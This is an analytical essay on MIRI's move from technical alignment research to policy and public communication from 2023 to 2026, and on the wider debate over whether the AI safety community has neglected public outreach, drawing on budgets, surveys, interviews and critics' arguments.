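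MIRI's spending in the first period was highest in 2020, when its team was largest, and lowest in 2022, after it cut research and before it formed the new teams. Roko, an Effective Altruism Forum user who asked in 2024 what MIRI was doing, put its assets at about $20 million at the end of 2022, with 11 people on the payroll. MIRI could have afforded several more years of research at its old pace, so lack of money doesn't explain the cuts.

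In January 2024, MIRI still planned to expand its research team, but its agent foundations group closed later that year. The group's members had trouble finding a new base. One participant in the discussion of MIRI's (2024) June newsletter said a new network had applied for money on behalf of several former members and received relatively little. MIRI kept a small amount of alignment research.

MIRI created two teams, one for communications and one for technical governance. By December 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time employees, including Soares and Yudkowsky. That is more than the five full-time equivalents McAleese attributed to all of MIRI's non-technical work. MIRI hoped to hire two to eight more people within three months.

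In its 2026 budget, MIRI projected $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research. The research figure is more than a quarter of the total, but it includes most of the governance team's work, so it overstates how much MIRI planned to spend on alignment.

When MIRI moved to policy and communications, it gave up a field it had helped to create and took on work in which it had little experience. It also risked its income, because nobody knew whether donors who had paid for mathematics would pay for a campaign. But its leaders had already decided that their main research programme had failed, so leaving it was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for people who still believed in it. The risk with donors is the more convincing sign of commitment, because MIRI announced the new strategy years before it tested their support with a fundraiser.

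### The book and the draft treaty

The move produced little visible work at first. A reader of the 2024 update complained that it contained barely any details of what MIRI had done that year, and a member of the communications team agreed. MIRI had spent much of the year on hiring, a larger office and long projects.

The largest of these was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. People as different as the former central banker Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon endorsed it. Some reviewers called it essential, while others dismissed it.

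MIRI says that several members of Congress told it the book had affected their thinking. It also says it was too early to judge the book's impact or to know whether the interest would lead to action. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

The technical governance team works on how a halt might operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. The team has also studied whether anyone could monitor the computing power used to train advanced models, and it took part in working groups on the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. In another paper, it compared four possible government responses to AI and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. A technical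 governance workshop at a leading 2026 machine learning conference accepted six more of the team's papers.

Some policy and communications work needs the same skills as technical safety research. MIRI's shift therefore partly changed what its researchers were trying to make possible, and was only partly a move from research to persuasion.

Staff also said in 2023 that MIRI's tax status as a 501(c)(3) charity limited what it could do on policy. If MIRI had chosen the fixed limits on lobbying, it could have used roughly $505,000 of $7.1 million in spending, or 7 per cent, for lobbying. Staff at first doubted that direct talks with policymakers should be a main focus, because they were far outside MIRI's expertise. By December 2025, MIRI was spending more and more time on these talks in Washington (MIRI, 2025), and Bourgon had testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

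### Donors and new tactics in 2026

In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It asked for $6 million and got $3.4 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About $1.8 million came from roughly 350 donors, and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. More than half the donors were new, but the returning ones gave 62 per cent of the individual donations. Many old supporters had evidently accepted MIRI's move to policy and communications, though the figures don't show how many others had stopped giving.

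Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave MIRI another $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, roughly tripling its reserves. Moskovitz's gift was almost three times what the fundraiser had raised, so MIRI's finances now reflect one rich man's opinion more than its popularity with donors in general.

The gift is also relevant to Habryka's claim that MIRI and Open Philanthropy belong to separate groups. Moskovitz, whose foundation was Open Philanthropy's main donor, helped fund MIRI's new work. But MIRI credits the gift to him personally, so it doesn't show that the grantmakers at Coefficient Giving would have funded the work too.

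MIRI's tactics have kept changing. In its communications strategy of May 2024, MIRI promised to be blunt and honest, mainly with policymakers, their advisers and the public. It also said that it would not invest in protests or grassroots advocacy, because they didn't suit its strengths. By March 2026 it was urging supporters to buy tickets for a documentary about AI risk, much as they had helped to promote the book (MIRI, 2026). MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will stay for the argument about extinction. The same newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco and asked readers to contact their political representatives. Advertising a march takes far less effort than organising one, but MIRI had moved some way towards mobilising its supporters.

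MIRI did this as its central demand was becoming less unusual. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, September 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain to ban superintelligence. That autumn, MIRI wrote that the global conversation about AI had begun, citing an Anthropic researcher's resignation, rogue AI incidents and calls from AI chief executives for a possible slowdown. Events like these might have changed opinions without MIRI's help. MIRI doesn't claim success, and its account of its own history says its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

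### What supporters and critics said

Several readers of the October 2023 announcement were pleased that MIRI would talk to the public. One was glad but apprehensive, and had earlier declined to help with a popular book on AI safety for fear of making things worse. Another reader was disappointed that MIRI had lost its technical momentum and hoped that other organisations would take up the work.

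In his *TIME* article, one of the first public efforts, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. One reader thought this wording had made his case easier to attack. Gretta Duleba, who had helped edit the article and by then managed MIRI's communications, agreed that the wording was a mistake.

The most informative criticism came from Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, who recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the strategy. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought its main strength over a longer period was research. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and arguments based on experiments rather than philosophy. She also expected MIRI to achieve more by influencing decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for major regulation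 within three years. The technical governance team does some of what she asked for, although MIRI put the public campaign first.

Other critics thought MIRI had given up on alignment too early. One argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. If so, their slow progress would be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. The critic pointed out that physicists in the late nineteenth century had searched for the ether for decades because they were committed to the wrong idea of space and time, and that special relativity then arrived quite suddenly.

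Another worry was that if alignment seemed to make progress over the next few years, people might stop listening to MIRI about other dangers, even if the progress turned out to be an illusion. A defender replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it proves wrong about alignment, people ought to trust it less.

A longer criticism followed MIRI's communications strategy. Its writer put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20 per cent and said several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent. The writer thought it premature to shut down a whole field because of informal arguments, and complained that MIRI made hardly any predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Someone answered that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Another participant objected that climate models also forecast conditions in 2040 and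 2070, so MIRI's theory ought to predict at least something before the disaster.

Except for Thiergart, these critics mostly disputed MIRI's beliefs about the world. Her objection was mainly about what MIRI was good at, so someone could agree with MIRI about the danger, the time available and the state of alignment research and still reach her conclusion.

### Does MIRI's change say anything about the community?

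MIRI, one of the field's oldest organisations, is a good counterexample to the claim that everyone important in AI safety puts technical research first. But its move to policy and communications can't show how common such changes are. MIRI is also a small part of the field. Its spending in 2025 was less than 2 per cent of the $400 million that Coefficient Giving is estimated to have given away that year.

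MIRI is also unusually pessimistic. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that Soares puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50 per cent. It compares this with about 10 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, and more than 10 per cent for Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's research scientists also expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

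A less pessimistic researcher can share MIRI's goal and still have good reason to stay in technical work. One participant in the discussion of the 2024 strategy, apparently a MIRI staff member, said they would be much less enthusiastic about government intervention if they thought someone might solve alignment in time.

Doubts about alignment don't always lead an organisation to policy work. Redwood Research works on AI control, which can be useful even if alignment fails. MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often encouraged researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood. The two organisations were on good terms and shared some fears, but Redwood kept to technical work.

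The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small research group, also changed direction but stayed within research. In 2025 it turned to the personalities that AI models adopt and to "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off. The comparison with MIRI is less exact because the group mainly aims to prevent extreme suffering rather than extinction. Still, the two changes would look alike in a record that noted only whether an organisation had changed its strategy.

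The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, has combined research with advocacy. In October 2026 its *AI Safety Newsletter* featured both a campaign called Team Human and a new introductory course. The Center also has a separate Action Fund that can lobby more freely. In 2023 a reader suggested that MIRI set up a similar sister organisation, but MIRI preferred to advise allies such as CAIP, the Washington advocacy group.

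All these organisations could see that the public took AI risk much more seriously after 2023. MIRI gave up most of its alignment research in response, while the Center for AI Safety added advocacy to its other work, and Redwood and the Center on Long-Term Risk remained research groups. Three comparisons are too few to show what was typical, but they make it hard to treat MIRI's decision as a sign that the rest of the community had also lost faith in technical research.

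## Has the community neglected public outreach?

Many people at MIRI and elsewhere believed for years that telling the public about very powerful AI would do more harm than good. Critics now count this reluctance among the AI safety community's worst mistakes. Other critics worry instead that a small network of safety advocates already has too much influence over AI policy.

People who want AI development paused often complain that the community has neglected public outreach. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, told Euan McLean for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that many people in AI safety had an "elite disruptor mindset" and hoped to steer the technology through back-room deals, without help from governments or the public. She would rather explain the danger to everyone, so that voters could press their governments to act.

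Journalists have made the same complaint. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a spring 2026 essay in Transformer, argues that the community kept its discussions among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, leaving a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turned up would shape the laws.

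The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, quantifies the neglect in a July 2026 post, *The current bottleneck is political will not research*. He puts the ratio of researchers to advocates in American AI governance at about 3.6 to one, slightly higher than the three to one that the head of CAIP estimated. (In McAleese's headcount, advocacy organisations had about 7 per cent of all staff.) He also compares the field's roughly 45 non-technical organisations with the 3,907 that have observer status at the UN climate talks. The comparison is rough, because climate campaigners started decades earlier and not every observer is a campaign group. He admits that he has a stake in the argument, since his organisation does advocacy.

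Critics from different backgrounds say the community has too much influence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to warn people about AI as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks effective altruists are "the devil". Even Jamie Bernardi, one of the people McLean interviewed, worried that AI safety had become a major voice in policy while relying on the judgement of a few leading thinkers.

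Both charges could be true, because a group that persuades officials in private can gain influence while neglecting the public, and working in private gives people a reason to distrust it. In Europe, though, companies have had much better access to officials than anyone else. According to figures in the CeSIA post, senior European Commission staff held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

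### Fear of speeding up AI

One reason for keeping quiet was the fear that people who heard how powerful AI could become might decide to build it. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which brought the danger to a wide audience in 2014, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. A Transformer article that calls for much more outreach accepts that the fear "wasn't paranoia".

Richard Ngo has since argued more generally that campaigns to raise awareness tend to backfire when the campaigners have no concrete proposals, because people act on their new concern by racing to build AI or starting another AI company. The head of CeSIA partly agrees, but replies that advocates now have clear requests to make, including support for rules that are about to come into force.

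The fear that public warnings would draw more companies into AI was more reasonable in 2014 than it is now. AI has had so much publicity since ChatGPT that a campaigner who talks about extinction is unlikely to give a company the idea of entering the market. The fear may still apply to governments. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials, and the head of CeSIA thinks the model may have raised their awareness of cyber risk more than all the campaign groups combined. But he says the European Union then pushed for sovereignty, while safety seemed to become even less of a priority. This was not a direct test of outreach, because Mythos was a company's product, but it suggests that officials who learn how capable AI is may want more of it at home.

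### Fear of making safety a partisan issue

Some members worried that publicity would associate AI safety with one political party and make laws harder to pass. Ben Cottier, another of McLean's interviewees, thought that hostile arguments online were already polarising the debate, and that nothing gets done about a polarised issue. Elmore accepted the risk but thought the benefits of reaching the public outweighed it. She suggested presenting the issue as a few AI companies against everyone else, which she thought would divide people less than attacking business or technology in general.

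The head of CeSIA answers that AI policy is already partisan. This is a weak reply, because a somewhat partisan issue can become more partisan. A reader looking back at one of Ngo's posts on strategy was much more pessimistic. He thought that under America's present electoral system, any issue voters care about strongly will split them by party, so campaigners have to give up some agreement to get more attention.

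So far the warning about extinction has drawn support from both ends of American politics. Steve Bannon endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and both authors met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Voters are uneasy about AI too. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, they viewed it less favorably on balance than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The parties still might not agree on a bill, and a poll about AI in general doesn't measure how people would divide over a ban on superintelligence.

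### Fear of losing credibility

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement for different reasons. He thinks the community's best assets are its reputation for expertise and the public's vague support for regulating AI, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He also expects a broad coalition to drop extinction risk, which the community cares about most. People may rally for child safety or a moratorium on data centres, but those demands aren't necessarily good policy and may do nothing to prevent extinction.

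People who want a coalition reply that the issue of extinction has little public support to lose. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, it came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the campaign group GuardRail Now, says campaigners have to take "side roads", such as parents' fears about their children, to reach the main subject. This might bring in many more people, but Leicht's objection is about what happens afterwards, when a legislator offers the coalition a child safety law and nothing else.

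Sherman's own career shows how outreach can damage a reputation. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted ways with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence. One case can't show that campaigning makes attacks more likely, and a Transformer article points out that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if activists' warnings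 reliably radicalised people. The article also argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. Still, an attack can discredit a movement that did nothing to cause it.

ControlAI offers the best evidence that people will listen to blunt talk about extinction. It cold-emails politicians and advertises to the public. According to Alfour, by February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and 112 had supported its campaign on extinction, superintelligence and binding regulation. He says people in the community had warned it to talk about current issues instead of extinction.

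If all 112 supporters had been at briefings, up to three-quarters of the lawmakers who heard ControlAI's case agreed to support it. But politicians who accept such a meeting are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and adding their names to a campaign requires little of them. A reader told Alfour that 35 MPs' signatures were not good evidence that his approach worked better than anyone else's. Another pointed to two House of Lords debates that January, one on extinction risks and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI has shown that speaking plainly to politicians doesn't always end the conversation, but it hasn't yet shown that these conversations lead to laws.

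Other policy groups still avoid the subject, though Alfour thinks practical compromises should wait until every politician has heard about the danger. The head of CeSIA says almost all the think tank staff who discuss existential risk freely with him are vaguer in public, and that CeSIA has been too. He now thinks CeSIA made a mistake when somebody persuaded it to remove the page about risks during a redesign of its website.

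In another of his examples, around ten civil society groups wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but their text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. The groups feared that officials who disagreed with one item would dismiss the whole submission. After two weeks of hesitation, CeSIA declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

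These groups were trying to influence policy, so a headcount could reasonably class their staff as advocates. But their submission contained nothing about extinction, the danger that worries the community most. Counting advocates may therefore overstate how much outreach the community does about that danger.

### Bankman-Fried's political plans

Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX tried to influence American politics more directly. In the LessWrong discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, one participant recalled hearing the plan from one of his representatives in early 2022. Bankman-Fried would give congressional candidates so much money, through political action committees, that effective altruists and AI safety advocates could dictate federal policy. The participant called this by far the most serious AI safety effort he had seen from effective altruists.

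Someone involved in policy work at the time thought this description was a caricature. He said the community's first serious political efforts had begun before Bankman-Fried backed them, and that Bankman-Fried's support "poisoned the well" when FTX collapsed. In his view, the collapse was the main reason those worried about existential risk did so little practical politics between 2022 and 2024.

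These are two people's memories, written about three years later. Open Philanthropy's recorded governance grants kept rising in 2023, so the collapse didn't stop all policy work. But it could have discouraged lobbying and election spending, which expose donors and politicians to more embarrassment than research does.

The episode is weaker evidence about public outreach. A donor who tries to win over Congress with campaign money is using the elite approach that Elmore criticises, on a larger scale. If his plan failed, that was no reason to think explaining AI risk to voters would fail too. But the same people would have had to do the explaining, and some voters would have associated them with FTX.

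### Does the community look as if it wants power?

Ngo thinks outsiders have good reason to be suspicious even when nobody has done anything wrong. In Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), he calls the community "structurally power-seeking", by which he means that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its power. His examples include:

- raising a lot of money
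- seeking influence in governments and companies
- trying to control which values AI systems learn
- preferring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants
- keeping research and models secret
- recruiting high school and university students.

Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members care a great deal about results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on elites who share their motives. He doesn't accuse them of being selfish, and he accepts that nobody can achieve much without some power. But outsiders can't know members' motives directly, and a sincere group may do the same things as a power-hungry one.

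Ngo argues that the rest of the world has defences against this. People attack billionaire philanthropy, journalists look for conspiracies, and AI ethics researchers ask whose values the machines will follow. He also counts the growth of the open-source AI movement as part of the backlash. He expected the struggle to get harder as more people realised that controlling AI was worth fighting over, because some of them would be extremely good at winning such fights.

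That prediction looks right. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political action committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. It is less clear that the community provoked this spending, because companies with so much at stake would probably have spent heavily on elections even if safety advocates had been few and modest.

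Ngo recommends informing the public and designing ways to stop anyone from gaining too much power over AI. He would also worry less about whether officials already fear AI and more about whether they are competent, since he expects the danger to become more obvious to everyone. In a later addition to the post, he advises people to stop thinking it is their job to *ensure* a good outcome, because somebody who believes this will try to control others, who will resist, which makes that person want even more control.

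His argument favours outreach that helps people judge for themselves, but not every campaign. In the comments he said that most proposals for AI safety regulation also seek power in his sense, because they would make safety advocates the judges of which models to allow. He thought MIRI had been seeking power in this sense since its turn to advocacy, because it supports policies that would strongly centralise power. By this standard, MIRI could reach millions of people and still alarm those who don't want anyone to have the authority to stop AI development.

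Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the post. He mentioned that AI companies seek power too, but one reader thought he should have dealt with his employer's ambitions more directly. Another suspected that OpenAI would benefit if the safety community had less influence. Neither objection shows that he was wrong about how the community looks from outside.

### What members said in 2023 and 2024

McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. He looked for people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also senior people he could easily reach. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it.

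When he asked about the community's big mistakes, they gave these answers:

| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 |
| Deferring too much to a few thinkers | 4 |
| Underrating public support and policy | 3 |
| Calling for a pause in AI development | 3 |

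McLean warns the numbers are minimums, because he didn't raise every subject with everyone. Even so, neglect of outreach was not a leading complaint, and just as many people thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Four of the six who criticised the community's communication thought some of its public voices were too extreme or too weird.

Transformer's writer uses the complaints about insularity to support the case for a popular movement, but the community could satisfy most of these critics by talking to more experts. Two people wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers, two wanted more contact with universities, and two thought computer scientists should listen to other disciplines. Only the last two complained about jargon that puts outsiders off.

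Several interviewees saw a role for politics. When McLean asked how the community might prevent a catastrophe, eight emphasised technical solutions and seven emphasised regulation, though two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. The technical solutions included safety testing that regulators could use. Three interviewees wanted to slow AI development.

Several interviewees' jobs fit what they said. Elmore campaigns in public, and Adam Gleave, who wanted more voices independent of AI companies, runs FAR.AI. Ngo criticised the pursuit of influence inside companies but was still at OpenAI in July 2024, though he has since become an independent researcher. The interviews ended before MIRI published its communications strategy and long before its book came out, so some interviewees may answer differently now.

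### What members said in 2025 and 2026

A survey from February 2026 gives a very different impression. Before an invitation-only summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the organisers asked participants which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources. The 58 respondents could each choose up to three of 14 options. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest, while technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15 per cent, or about nine people.

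The question was about additional resources, so the result is good evidence that these people thought there was too little advocacy, but it can't show how they would divide the whole budget.

One critic said that the organisers had invited people who already held similar views and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle. He guessed that the group represented about 30 per cent of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that some participants had probably answered before reading the memos. Other readers doubted that the summit had included enough people who share the views of MIRI or PauseAI. If there were few such people, the support for advocacy is more striking, because they would presumably have added to it. The published answers were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the people who wanted more advocacy were doing any themselves.

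*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 LessWrong essay by a community member, objected to Tegmark's division into two camps and proposed two plans instead. Plan 1 is to get countries to stop the race to superintelligence, so that people can build it safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The essay argued that Plan 2 had far more funding, so extra work on Plan 1 would do more good, even in the view of many people who were less hopeful about Plan 1.

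The essay gives no funding figures to support this. Its writer also excludes from Plan 1 any policy work that does nothing about existential risk. Like Tegmark's camps, the two plans don't separate technical work from governance, so even if Plan 2 gets most of the money, technical research may not. The writer's behaviour is better evidence of conviction. After three and a half years mostly on alignment research, the writer was moving to Plan 1 because there was too little time left.

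In the comments, one participant listed reasons why somebody might avoid campaigning for a halt, such as wanting to seem important or not wanting to look odd in front of friends. The same person admitted that there were also respectable reasons, namely that a long pause might become unstable, that the controls might create a stifling bureaucracy, and that world leaders might not agree to anything until they had seen a frightening demonstration. Another participant doubted that many people who gave these respectable reasons were sincere, but the first had talked to several such people and thought they were.

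A former effective altruist was harsher in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*. He concluded that the vast majority of the movement's money, power and influence supported racing to superintelligence "safely", and he asked readers for counterexamples. Like the essay's claim, his was an impression rather than a calculation. Both discussions attracted people with strong opinions, so they are useful for their arguments but not for estimating what most members think.

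### Who campaigned in 2025 and 2026?

Long-standing members have done some of the recent public campaigning, but newcomers and industry have also done a lot of it. The table gives examples.

| Activity | People behind it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's campaign for a halt | Long-standing members | $3.2 million for outreach in its 2026 budget |
| ControlAI's briefings | A specialist campaign group | More than 150 British lawmakers by February 2026 |
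| Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco, March 2026 | Organised by Michaël Trazzi, with Soares and Elmore among the speakers | Between a few dozen and about 200 people |
| Frame Fellowship | An accelerator that helps video makers and influencers explain AI safety | Eight weeks |
| GuardRail Now | Sherman, who took up the issue after reading Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* | No figure |
| Leading the Future | AI executives and venture capitalists | More than $75 million reported, for the industry's side |

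The protest was small for a city with a long history of demonstrations. Transformer's writer noted that the marchers were mostly men and nearly all white, whereas in the Seismic poll women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. The organisers wanted chief executives to commit to a pause if every other company did the same, which is harder to express in a slogan than a demand about jobs. McCoy thinks jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw the large crowds.

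Funding is just as lopsided. Leading the Future has reported raising more than 20 times MIRI's 2026 outreach budget. The comparison isn't exact, since MIRI's figure is a single charity's planned spending for one year and Leading the Future's is money raised for elections by a whole network. But even if everyone in the community put outreach first, it would have trouble competing with the industry on advertising.

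It is harder to say whether all this activity has changed politicians' minds. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* says that 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or AI as capable as people, up from a handful in early 2023. It also says that the number doubled about every five and a half months, which can't be right for the whole period, because going from five to 40 takes only three doublings. The increase is still impressive, but Congress was also reacting to ChatGPT and later models. Only about three of the 40 had reached the highest level of understanding and commitment on the post's scale.

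The head of CeSIA doesn't expect a single meeting to achieve much. He cites research in which ten-minute conversations on voters' doorsteps shifted their attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is very small even though the method is one of the most effective known. He concludes that politicians need to hear the same message many times from independent people, and that funders should stop using the fact that somebody else already covers an institution as a reason to reject groups. He recalls senior people telling him that an institution was "covered" when one person had given one talk there in 2023.

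A funder could draw the opposite conclusion from the same study, since a method with such small effects is expensive to use on a whole country. His reply would be that he wants to reach only the 100 to 1,000 people who decide on AI policy, which is much cheaper but also less public. Elmore wants ordinary voters to pressure governments, while CeSIA wants to talk to governments directly, so two people who both say the community neglects outreach may want outreach to do quite different things.

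Some of the most prominent recent warnings have come from AI companies. By autumn 2026, several of their chief executives were talking about a possible slowdown, and people listen to them partly because they run the companies that would have to slow down. If the community includes everyone who fears an existential catastrophe, these statements are part of its outreach. Under a narrower definition, the executives are the people campaigners have been trying to persuade.
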